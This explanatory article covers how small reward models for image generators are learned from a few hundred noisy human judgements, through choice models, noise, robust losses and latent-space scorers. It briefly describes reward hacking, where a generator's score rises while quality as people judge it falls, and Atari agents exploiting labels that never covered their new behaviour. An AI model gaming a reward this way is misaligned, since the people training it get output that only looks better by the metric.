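# Learning reward models from sparse, noisy human feedback for generative models

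## What is a preference model, and why train a small one from little feedback?

A preference model is a program that predicts how people will judge the outputs of a generative model. It takes an output, such as an image, and returns a score. If the model is good, people tend to prefer images with higher scores. Programs that score outputs to steer or train a generator are called reward models, and a preference model is a reward model fitted to human judgements.

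Suppose a person wants images of a single blue rose in a vase. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model from 2022, succeeds in about 35% of attempts. The other images show several roses, a rose of the wrong colour, or no vase. A more elaborate prompt written by GPT-4 raises the success rate only to 48%. The person would struggle to write a rule that separates good images from bad ones, but can judge an image at a glance and is willing to judge a few hundred. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave raters this task, and 512 judgements brought the success rate to about 81%.

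Getting from the glances to the 81% requires a model that can use a few hundred judgments of old images to score an image nobody has seen yet.

### The generator and its internal codes

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its builders took a very large number of captioned images, compressed each into a much smaller block of numbers, mixed in random noise, and trained a network to recover the clean block from the noisy one with the caption as a hint. In symbols, the noisy block at step t is

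z_t = α_t · z_0 + σ_t · ε

where z_0 is the clean block, ε is random noise, and the coefficients α_t and σ_t shift the weight from the one to the other as t grows.

To make a new image, the generator runs this in reverse. It starts from the initial noise, a block of random numbers. At each of about 50 steps, the network removes a little of the noise, guided by the prompt. The intermediate blocks are called noisy latents, and the final one is the clean latent. A separate network, the decoder, turns the clean latent into pixels, which are all the rater sees. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the initial noise together determine the image, so the same prompt with new noise gives a different image, such as another rose or three roses.

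All these blocks are in the generator's latent space, the space of internal codes, or latents, from which it produces its outputs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image or a text, such that similar inputs get similar lists. A preference model almost always takes an embedding or a latent as input rather than raw pixels, and this input already contains much of the processing needed to recognise roses.

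A generative adversarial network, the leading kind of image generator before diffusion, is simpler than a diffusion model. It turns a single latent vector into an image in one pass, so there are no intermediate stages to inspect. A diffusion model offers several places to attach a preference model (the initial noise, any noisy latent, the clean latent, or the image), and the choice among them matters.

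### What a rater can say

The quickest judgement to give is a good/bad label. Hiranaka and colleagues timed it at roughly half a second per image, so 512 labels take a little over four minutes, not counting the wait for the images to be generated.

A rating requires more from a person, who must choose a number on a scale. The number carries information about degree, but one person may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same person's ratings may drift over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

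In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs and picks one, but real raters need other options. The interface in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also lets them say that two clips are equally good or that they cannot compare them, and training excludes the pairs they cannot compare. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tried three designs for a public image-generation site: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. Two images with ties did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters.

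Raters can also pick the best of several outputs, or rank them all. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated each image and then ranked the four to nine images made for each prompt. A full ranking of nine images gives 36 pairwise choices, while picking the best of four gives only three because it doesn't order the rest.

By the same count, a rater who sorts 64 roses into 20 good and 44 bad has implied 880 pairwise choices in about half a minute. These choices are not independent, because one careless "good" on a purple rose corrupts 44 of them.

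Feedback is noisy when the label might change if the same person judged again or someone else did. This happens because raters are careless or differ in their judgments. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn noisy choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output x a score r(x). Then the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

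P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose image a shows one blue rose and scores 2.0, while image b shows two and scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks a. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, using the gap between two players' points to predict how often the stronger one wins.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training runs the formula backwards. For each recorded choice the loss is

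loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and training adjusts the preference model until the total loss over all choices is as small as possible. In the example, a rater who picks a adds 0.31 to the loss, and a rater who picks b adds 1.31. Differentiating the loss shows how hard each choice pulls on the two scores: in proportion to 1 − P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one. Surprising labels move the model most. This is what one wants if the surprise is informative, and the opposite if the rater's finger slipped.

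Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors even on obvious pairs. When the scores differ by 7, a single label favoring the lower-scored option adds about 7.0 to the loss under the plain formula and about 3.0 with this allowance.

Good/bad labels can be modelled the same way. A fixed threshold c replaces the rival image's score, so the probability that image a is labelled "good" is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − c))), which is ordinary logistic regression.

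The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Systems that use the scores for further training therefore rescale them first. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* rescales them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula also ranks all outputs in a single order, so no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a rater who tends to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

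An older alternative, from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone in 1927, tells a more explicit story about where the noise comes from. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, use it in this form: what the rater perceives in an output is its true score plus a random error from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ², and the rater picks whichever output looks better at that moment. Then

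P(a over b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(2σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. With σ = 1, the two roses above come out at 76%, against 73% under Bradley-Terry.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone as models in which the rater prefers a whenever the score difference exceeds a random error. The error is logistic in Bradley-Terry and Gaussian in Thurstone.

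The two models differ on pairs where one output scores much higher than the other. At a score difference of 5, Bradley-Terry predicts that people will choose the lower-scoring output about once in 150 choices, and Thurstone with σ = 1 predicts about once in 5,000. A labeling mistake on an obvious pair therefore distorts the learned scores more under Thurstone. But Thurstone has an explicit noise parameter, σ, which an engineer can raise for outputs that are hard to judge. Otherwise, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

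### What the score is for

The simplest use of a preference model is to score several generated images and keep the best. Kirstain and colleagues did this with their own model, PickScore, and raters preferred the images it selected to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

Selection works well when the generator already succeeds fairly often. At a 35% success rate, eight attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one proper blue rose, which a perfect preference model would find. At a 1% success rate, the same chance requires about 350 attempts. Selection also cannot produce anything the generator would not have produced anyway.

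A second use is to guide sampling. If the preference model is differentiable, one can compute which small change to a latent would raise the score, make that change, and repeat. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu et al., 2026) applies 30 such steps to the initial noise. Other methods adjust the noisy latents during denoising. The generator itself doesn't change, so the process must be repeated for each new image.

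Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained generator, changing its weights so that all its later outputs shift towards higher scores. The survey *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) makes its main distinction here, between methods that alter the model and methods that alter a single generation. The same preference model can be used for both. For example, *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to guide sampling and to compute training targets for the generator.

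A common way to fine-tune is policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as a random decision, draws a batch of images, scores them, and makes the decisions that led to high scores more probable. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, worked this out for diffusion models. The update follows the direction

r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t)

averaged over many images: the score of the finished image, times the direction that would make each step on the way to it more likely. The method never differentiates the score itself, so it works even with a bare human verdict.

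Fan and colleagues also add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the tuned generator's probability distribution moves away from the original's. Without it, the generator may lose skills that the preference model never measured. The extreme case is reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

Policy gradients also bring in the word "sparse", which causes a good deal of confusion. In reinforcement learning, a reward is sparse if it arrives rarely. In the set-up of Fan and colleagues, the reward is zero at every denoising step except the last, which Feng and colleagues call a sparse terminal reward. This makes credit hard to assign, because a high score for an image after 50 steps doesn't show which of those steps contributed to it.

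Sparse human feedback means having few labels relative to the range of outputs that the preference model must score. This is a separate problem from sparse reward. PickScore learned from more than half a million choices, yet a generator trained on its scores still gets no reward until the image is finished, so more labels do not solve the credit problem. A model trained on only 500 labels could score every intermediate step, but those extra scores would not add information about what the person wants.

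### Where the idea comes from

The modern form of the method goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who worked on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran in parallel. An agent acted to maximise a predicted reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose between them. A reward predictor was repeatedly refitted to all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The predictor was an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task, and raters compared the pairs on which the networks disagreed most.

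It worked on remarkably little. With 700 comparisons the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on the simulated robotics tasks. With 900, in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function to hand. (The human-feedback results on the standard tasks come from single runs, and the authors supplied the backflip labels themselves, so these raters knew very well what they were looking for.)

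The most instructive result came when the team collected all comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and the agents failed in odd ways. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The labels in this test came from the game's own score, so they contained no human error. The agents failed because they changed as they learned and reached situations that no label covered. This is the original argument for online training, which collects new labels on the current generator's outputs as learning proceeds, over offline training, which uses a fixed set of labels collected beforehand.

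Image generation nevertheless came to rely mostly on large preference datasets collected offline. Xu and colleagues spent two months collecting 136,892 expert comparisons for their preference model ImageReward. PickScore followed within weeks, trained on 583,747 choices from 4,375 users of a public website. It embeds the prompt and the image separately with CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions. The score is essentially the inner product of the two embeddings, which is large when they point the same way. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 1.17 million comparisons and replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model, a change that Liu and colleagues describe as the general trend.

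### Why a large model does not settle the matter

These models are good at what they do. Why not take one off the shelf for the blue rose?

Hiranaka and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion against PickScore on the blue rose task and got 71% successes, double the untuned rate, without any feedback from the rater. On a second task, mountains seen from a train window, the same procedure gave 37.5%, against 41.2% for the untuned generator. With 200 test images, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that PickScore did harm, but PickScore clearly didn't help. They guess that this is because people in general prefer a landscape without a window frame in it. Online human labels raised the success rate on the same task to 99.5%.

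The way these datasets are built makes this likely. For HPSv3, 9 to 19 annotators judged each of most of the pairs, and Ma and colleagues kept such a pair for training only if confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ, which are the ones that matter to somebody with an unusual goal.

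The PickScore results hint at something similar. Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicts users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what each user had in mind when writing the prompt. So PickScore guessed better than outsiders did, but both missed a good deal that the user knew.

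Bai and colleagues offer a fairly clean measurement of how much personalization improves a preference model, based on 631 users of the Pick-a-Pic site. Their system scores each image along 50 shared visual dimensions, and a person's preference model is 50 weights, fitted to that person's own choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Personal weights raised the system's accuracy in predicting held-out choices to 77.1%, from 69.5% with one set of weights for everybody.

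Most of these users had supplied more than 60 training pairs, and the underlying scorer had learned from about 36,000 pairs from other people. The personal part can be small because it builds on that earlier training.

It also needs to be small. The 50 dimensions compress 512 visual attributes, and fitting a separate weight for each attribute to a few dozen choices would mostly fit noise. Even with well over a hundred thousand comparisons, ImageReward overfit quickly, and Xu and colleagues had to freeze part of the network. The risk of overfitting is much greater for a person with a few hundred labels on blue roses, and spending two months collecting expert comparisons is impractical for such a narrow subject.

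A small preference model is also fast. It is a surrogate that scores outputs in place of a slower judge, which may be a person or a larger reward model. If fine-tuning calls for 100,000 scored images, a rater who takes half a second on each would need 14 hours without a break. A large vision-language model can replace the rater, but Liu and colleagues point out that querying it repeatedly during training takes a lot of compute. A few small layers on top of codes that the generator has already computed take very little compute to run, and one can refit them each time the rater supplies another batch of labels.

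## How much can a few unreliable judgements teach?

A few hundred ratings from one person can train a useful preference model, even if that person would change some of the ratings when asked again. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere worked with three organisations of disabled people, two in Kenya and one in the United States. One representative of each organisation rated generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they portrayed the community. The researchers aimed for 300 ratings per organisation and fine-tuned a vision-language model on each set.

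Before tuning, the model's scores had essentially no relation to the representatives' ratings of new images. After tuning, Kendall's tau (the share of image pairs that the model and the representative put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders) was 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for the three communities. When used as filters, the tuned models let through 20–50% of the images that the representatives rated badly, while the untuned model let through 95–100%. The tuned models also rejected 10–31% of the good images.

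The representative behind the 0.22 re-rated some images six months later, and the two rounds agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.54. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version counts small disagreements less than large ones. The researchers use 0.54 as a reference for how well a model could do, but it isn't a hard limit, because a model averages over many ratings and so can in principle predict a person's next rating better than that person's own earlier rating of the same image does.

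### Four sources of noise

Some wrong labels are accidental mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give an example from the Pick-a-Pic dataset in which, for a prompt describing the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the user chose the image that looks worse in both quality and match with the prompt. If such mistakes don't systematically favour one kind of image, averaging over enough labels cancels out their effect.

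A single rater can also be inconsistent over time. In the six-month test, most changes were one step on the scale, and several scores fell because the representative now noticed a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers interpret this as the standard becoming stricter, though they add that the second batch was smaller and may have allowed a closer look. Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation around a stable standard, but if the standard has changed, the average reflects one the person didn't hold at either time.

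Raters also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people two images of "a human girl who used to be a cat", and 18 of them (72%) preferred the left one. More votes would give a more precise estimate of that share, but the other seven people did not make a mistake. Averaging gives the majority's view, and whether a model should adopt that view depends on whose preferences it should represent.

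Finally, one output may be better in one respect and worse in another. The representatives in the disability study could not say consistently whether an image that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that left the disability out, so the researchers asked for ratings instead of comparisons. Averaging many answers shows which fault people weigh more heavily overall, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, which can make preferences cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

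Suppose a rater compares three images of a blue rose on colour, number of roses and vase. From best to worst, the images rank a, c, b on colour; b, a, c on number of roses; and c, b, a on vase. If the rater picks whichever image in a pair is better on two of the three criteria, they will prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences form a cycle, which breaks the assumption, shared by the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, that one score per output explains the choices.

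Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, write that researchers rarely check this assumption and that violations are common. They developed statistical tests for circular preferences and found substantial circularity in real data. Their result concerns paired comparisons in general, so it doesn't establish how often raters of generated images have circular preferences.

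The Bradley-Terry model can also misfit human judgements because it compares clips by their total reward. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) cites work on robots that earn reward only at a goal. Two clips that both end before the robot reaches the goal have equal total reward, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

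### How much raters agree

Recent measurements of agreement on generated images vary a good deal. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three judgements were collected on each of 160 image pairs, and they were unanimous for 73.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.69. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used image pairs in which one image was correct by construction and the other was wrong but more stereotypical. Six raters with research or master's training reached an average kappa of 0.68, but kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between individual pairs of raters, so two people may disagree even when a question has a right answer.

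The form of the question also affects how much raters agree. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared pairwise choices with ratings for aesthetic judgements and found more agreement in the pairwise choices. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some raters gave extreme scores of 1 or 5 to 10% of images, and others to as many as 81%. Asking raters to choose between two images removes the effect of a habit of scoring everything high, although raters still differed in how readily they declared a tie.

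### What random flips cost

The cost of slips is easy to calculate. Suppose raters would truly pick image a over image b with probability p, and a share e of the labels then flips at random. A recorded vote for a is either a real vote for a that survived or a vote for b that flipped, so the recorded probability is

p′ = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

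p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)·(p − ½)

Random flips therefore shrink a's lead over an even split by the factor 1 − 2e. With n labels and a weak preference, the recorded share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For the lead to equal two standard errors, one needs

n ≈ 1 / ((1 − 2e)² · (p − ½)²)

Detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 100 clean labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, it takes about 278, or 2.8 times as many. At that rate, 512 labels carry about as much information as 184 clean ones. Flipped labels increase the number needed by a larger factor when the preference is strong, but strong preferences need few labels to begin with.

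The flip rate e can't be observed directly, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. If two raters have the same true preference on each pair and each independently flips their answer with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². When both options are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa = (1 − 2e)². Matching a given number of error-free labels then takes about 1/kappa times as many noisy ones. The 65% agreement among ImageReward's annotators corresponds to a kappa of 0.30 and a flip rate of about 23%, so about 3.3 times as many labels are needed. This estimate treats all disagreement as error, so it overstates the flip rate when raters' true preferences differ.

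Zhang and colleagues measured how flipped labels affect a generator by reversing random labels in a 959,000-pair version of Pick-a-Pic and training on the result with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO fits the generator directly to the choices, without a separate preference model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss and scores an output by how much more probable it is under the tuned generator than under the original. The last two columns give the share of DPO's improvement in ImageReward score that remained when labels were flipped, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

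| Labels flipped | Lead left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed | Gain kept, SD 1.5 | Gain kept, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× | 65% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8× | 48% | 53% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3× | 32% | 42% |

With this many pairs, a lack of data is unlikely to explain the loss. The shrinkage is a better explanation. Flipped labels look like labels from people with weaker preferences, so the generator moves less. The SDXL column follows 1 − 2e quite closely, but the match may be partly luck, since ImageReward scores don't necessarily scale in proportion.

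### Why systematic errors are worse

Randomly flipping labels with probability e moves every observed preference rate towards 50%, but never past it as long as e is below one half. A systematic error can reverse the preference.

Suppose 55% of raters would prefer image a after a careful look, but image b is brighter. If 20% of all labels flip at random, a still gets 53% of the votes. If instead 20% of the people who would have chosen a choose b because it is brighter, a gets 44%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. With the larger sample, we could therefore conclude that a is ahead if the errors are random, but we would conclude with great confidence, and wrongly, that b is ahead if the errors are systematic.

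*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared two ways of flipping preference labels for a language model: at random, or according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Dr. DPO, a training loss whose explicit noise model did not match the length-dependent flips, did worse than plain DPO once those flips reached 20%.

The same problem arises when an engineer adds labels from an AI judge to a small set of human labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that these judges are systematically biased relative to people, so naively mixing the two kinds of label can skew training. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, the AI labels would have far more influence on the result.

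### When the winning image scores lower

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) used the large Pick-a-Pic dataset to train a preference model that scores noisy latents. It assumes that an image preferred when finished would still be preferred with noise added. This is doubtful if the image was preferred for its fine detail despite matching the prompt less well, because heavy noise can hide that detail.

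To see how common such cases are, the researchers scored the winning and losing images automatically. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the image they beat. About 40% scored lower on CLIP Score and on VQAScore, two measures of how well an image matches its prompt. Over 70% scored lower on aesthetics or CLIP Score.

The researchers then kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on both measures of text match and no more than 0.5 points lower on aesthetics. This left 168,539 of the 511,840 pairs that had a winner, or about a third.

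The 70% figure does not show that most of the human labels were bad, because it measures their disagreement with automatic scorers. If a winner has about a 50% chance of matching or beating the loser on aesthetics and a 60% chance on CLIP Score, and the two are independent, it does both only 30% of the time. When an aesthetic scorer agrees with users barely more often than chance, its disagreement with a particular user is weak evidence that the user was wrong.

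*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) also provides direct evidence that people make such trade-offs on purpose. More than 40 AI researchers judged pairs of images overall and on six attributes. Their overall judgements correlated closely with aesthetics and only weakly with whether the requested objects were present. The filter removes any pair in which a user knowingly chose the prettier image over the more literal one.

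### Does filtering help?

The filter did improve the final generator on automatic measures. When the researchers used the preference model to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, filtering raised the GenEval score from 45.7 to 48.4 and PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

A stricter filter, with no allowance for lower aesthetics, kept 101,573 pairs. It raised the aesthetic score from 5.77 to 6.39 but left GenEval almost where it was without filtering. A looser filter, with an allowance of one point, kept 201,885 pairs and gave the best GenEval result, but its PickScore was slightly lower than with no filter. Moving this one threshold by half a point changed what the preference model rewarded, so setting the filter means choosing priorities as well as removing noise.

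Filtering by human agreement has a different drawback, which is that it removes ambiguous pairs that a preference model still has to score in use. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two people judged the same 350 image pairs. An automatic judge matched single raters 74.8% of the time, and 82.4% of the time on pairs where both raters agreed and the judge also detected a difference. The same judge matched more often because the ambiguous pairs had been removed.

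### Are repeated labels worth the money?

For training, labelling new pairs is usually better than relabelling old ones. If each label is wrong 20% of the time at random, the majority of three labels is wrong 10.4% of the time, but each pair then needs three labels. By the formula above, 300 labels carry as much information as 63 clean labels when they cover 100 pairs, and as much as 108 when they cover 300 different pairs.

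Test sets are different because each label should be dependable. For *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 trained annotators voted on every image pair, and splits such as 7–6–2 went to arbitration. If each annotator erred at random 20% of the time, a majority of 15 would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. But a majority label for the two cat-girl images would hide that more than a quarter of people disagreed.

A few repeated judgements are still useful, because without them an engineer cannot tell which kind of noise the data contain. Asking the same person twice reveals slips and drift, and asking several people once each reveals disagreement as well.

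Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper kind of vote, in which four automatic scorers joined the original human label. Training on the majority verdict raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.16 to 0.32. However, they evaluated the result with the same four scorers, so it mainly shows that training a generator on these scorers' votes raises the scores they give it.

### Losses that allow for noise

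Another remedy is to keep every label and change the loss. Christiano and colleagues did this when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. A more recent version is Robust DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives its loss as

corrected loss = ((1 − e)·L(w, l) − e·L(l, w)) / (1 − 2e)

where L(w, l) is the ordinary loss for the recorded winner w and loser l, and L(l, w) is the loss with the two swapped. To see why it works, average over the flips. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and with probability e it is reversed. The swapped terms cancel, and what remains is exactly the loss on the true label.

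The correction removes the bias but cannot restore the information lost to wrong labels. Dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies the random variation in the loss, and at e = 0.5 the labels carry no information. The bias also cancels only on average. On a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in the recorded winner, whereas the ordinary loss levels off at zero. A flexible model trained on few labels could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, so the correction needs to be combined with some other limit on the scores.

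On the original Pick-a-Pic labels, Robust DPO gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an ImageReward score of 0.20, against 0.16 for plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive-DPO, reached 0.43. It checks each label against several snapshots of the generator taken during training, and gives the pair less weight if the snapshots don't support the label or their confidence in it fluctuates. With 20% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34 and plain DPO scored 0.00.

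This suggests that the noise in Pick-a-Pic is not mainly randomly flipped labels. But automatic scorers graded the results, and a method that plays down minority labels should get high scores from scorers trained on what most people like. Zhang and colleagues' own tests also give reason for caution, because plain fine-tuning on the winning images scored well even though they describe the images it produced as low in quality.

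Vatsa and colleagues use a loss that trains diffusion-based robot controllers to satisfy most of the preference labels instead of all of them. In a task where the robot should pass obstacles on the left, it did so in 88% of runs with clean labels and 84% with 30% of the labels flipped. The engineer has to guess the flip rate, and the method works best when the guess is equal to the true rate or slightly above it.

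The test was also easier than learning from real human feedback. The researchers paired every good run with every bad run and then flipped the labels on individual pairs, so each run still appeared in many correct comparisons. A person who mislabels a whole run would corrupt every pair that contains it.

### Restricting what the reward model can represent

An earlier remedy, from Xue, An and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), limits the reward model itself. Their model compressed each input into a small random code before scoring it. A KL penalty kept the distribution of codes close to a fixed Gaussian, which limited how much information the model could retain about each input and so reduced how much an odd label could distort the scores. They also trained an ensemble and gave more weight to the members whose codes were further from the Gaussian, which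 they took as a sign of confidence.

The tests used simulated robots and 100 simulated annotators, each with an error rate between 0 and 20%. On a walking task, the standard method scored about 1,000 with a perfect annotator and roughly half that with the 100 imperfect ones. The new method recovered almost all of the loss, but it needed an unusually heavy penalty. On a running task, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 increased the score from around 200 to nearly 600.

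The result most relevant to a system with one rater is that, with a single imperfect annotator, the method fell short of the perfect teacher. It clearly outperformed the standard method only with ten or more annotators. The simulated annotators also all based their choices on the same true reward, so they differed in their errors and in how far ahead they looked, but not in their underlying preferences.

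### Making more pairs from the same labels

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method for creating more preference data for language models when labels are scarce. LENS creates new embeddings without writing new answers. It takes the embeddings of answers that people have already compared, 4,096 numbers each, and trains a variational autoencoder on them. This network compresses each embedding into a code of 16 numbers and reconstructs the embedding from it, with training that makes nearby codes give similar outputs. An extra loss term pushes the codes of preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to the codes, keeps the most plausible results and turns them back into embeddings. The new embeddings inherit the labels of the old ones, and a small network learns to score both old and new embeddings.

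Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs, used the trained scorer to pick the best of 16 answers, and had a separate large reward model grade the picks. The average grade rose from 1.43 without synthetic data to 2.20 when synthesis expanded the data eightfold. The best method that generated and labelled new text reached 1.93 and took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for their method. With only 100 original pairs, expanding the data fourfold raised the grade from 0.68 to 0.93. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, so the compression matters.

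LENS assumes that small changes to an embedding don't change which answer people prefer. Tao and colleagues checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, which ranked 93.9% of the synthetic pairs in their original order. No person judged the synthetic pairs, which have no text to read.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is weaker than presented. The paper concludes that synthesis can help whenever there are more than about 66 original pairs, but the last step of the proof reverses an inequality. With the paper's estimates, the condition is N^0.24 < 2.73, where N is the number of original pairs, and this holds for fewer than about 66 pairs. As N grows, the error from having few labels shrinks faster than the error from imperfect synthesis, so the synthesis error eventually becomes the larger of the two. The evidence for gains at 100 pairs and above therefore comes from the experiments,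 not the theorem.

Synthesis also does not correct wrong labels. If a rater reversed one of the original pairs, LENS makes reversed copies of it, which increases the weight of the error along with that of the other pairs.

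## How can a preference model use the generator's latent space?

LENS works on embeddings that a language model has already computed. Similarly, a preference model for images can score the latents that an image generator computes while making an image, instead of the pixels. The three possible inputs to score are the decoded image, the clean latent just before decoding, and the noisy latents during generation.

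### What each place saves and loses

The decoded image is what the rater saw, and any existing scorer, such as PickScore, works on it. Updating the generator with the score's gradient requires passing that gradient back through the scorer, the decoder and the denoising steps. Every stage must be differentiable and keep its intermediate results in memory. *DOLLAR* (Ding, Jin et al., 2024) fine-tunes a generator of ten-second, 128-frame videos. Running PickScore on one such clip takes 5.9 GB of GPU memory, but computing the gradient takes more than 90 GB, which does not fit on an 80 GB card.

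A preference model that scores the clean latent doesn't need to decode it into an image. The latent already contains all the information in the image, because the decoder is a fixed function, but the scorer can still miss faults that stand out only in pixels. Liu and colleagues warn that optimisation may then amplify these faults. The scorer also works for only one latent space. Its gradient doesn't pass through the decoder but must still pass back through the denoising steps. Feng and colleagues point out that over a full chain of steps, the gradient fades before it reaches the early steps, which determine the layout.

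A score for a noisy latent is available before the image is finished. An image scorer can provide one only by a detour: estimate the clean latent from the noisy one, decode the estimate, and score the result. The estimate is

ẑ_0 = (z_t − σ_t · ε̂) / α_t

where ε̂ is the network's guess at the noise. At high noise this produces a blur unlike anything in the scorer's training data. A scorer that reads the noisy latent directly needs no estimate and no decoder, and its gradient applies at the very step where one computes it.

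With a deterministic sampler, a noisy latent and the prompt determine the finished image, but recovering that image requires running the remaining steps. The scorers below learn from a different kind of noisy latent, made by adding fresh noise to a finished image. This noise destroys detail, so many images could have produced the same noisy latent. The best a scorer can do is predict the average score of those images.

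### Imitating an image scorer from clean latents

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) wanted to fine-tune generators that make an image in one or two steps (*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*). Policy gradients work badly on these generators because a two-step generator adds random noise only once, after the first step. The second step is deterministic, so policy gradients have no random decision to adjust there.

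LaSRO replaces the reward with a differentiable surrogate. The generator makes images, ImageReward ranks the decoded versions, and the surrogate learns to rank the clean latents in the same order, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This initial training takes 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Fine-tuning takes another 48 hours and alternates between one update of the generator and one update of the surrogate on the generator's newest outputs.

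The same method works when the original reward has no gradient. Jia and colleagues used it with a reward that is the number of yes answers from a question-answering model when asked whether each object in the prompt appears and has the right attributes. A person's click on "good" or "bad" is also a reward without a gradient.

With ImageReward as the target, the two-step generator's average score on prompts outside the training set rose from 0.78 to 1.00, while the best of three alternatives without a surrogate reached 0.84. For one-step images, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.95. Freezing the surrogate during fine-tuning gave worse results. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents did worse when all comparisons were collected at the start.

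More surprisingly, the surrogate also outperformed ImageReward's own gradient. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's robustness to noise in the reward. But all these results are ImageReward scores, which the surrogate imitates, so they show that it passes on ImageReward's preferences effectively, not whether people like the images more.

LaSRO's surrogate takes little compute compared with decoding and scoring every image, but it is about as large as a common version of CLIP. It consists of the first half of a compressed version of SDXL with a convolutional head on top, and all its weights are trainable.

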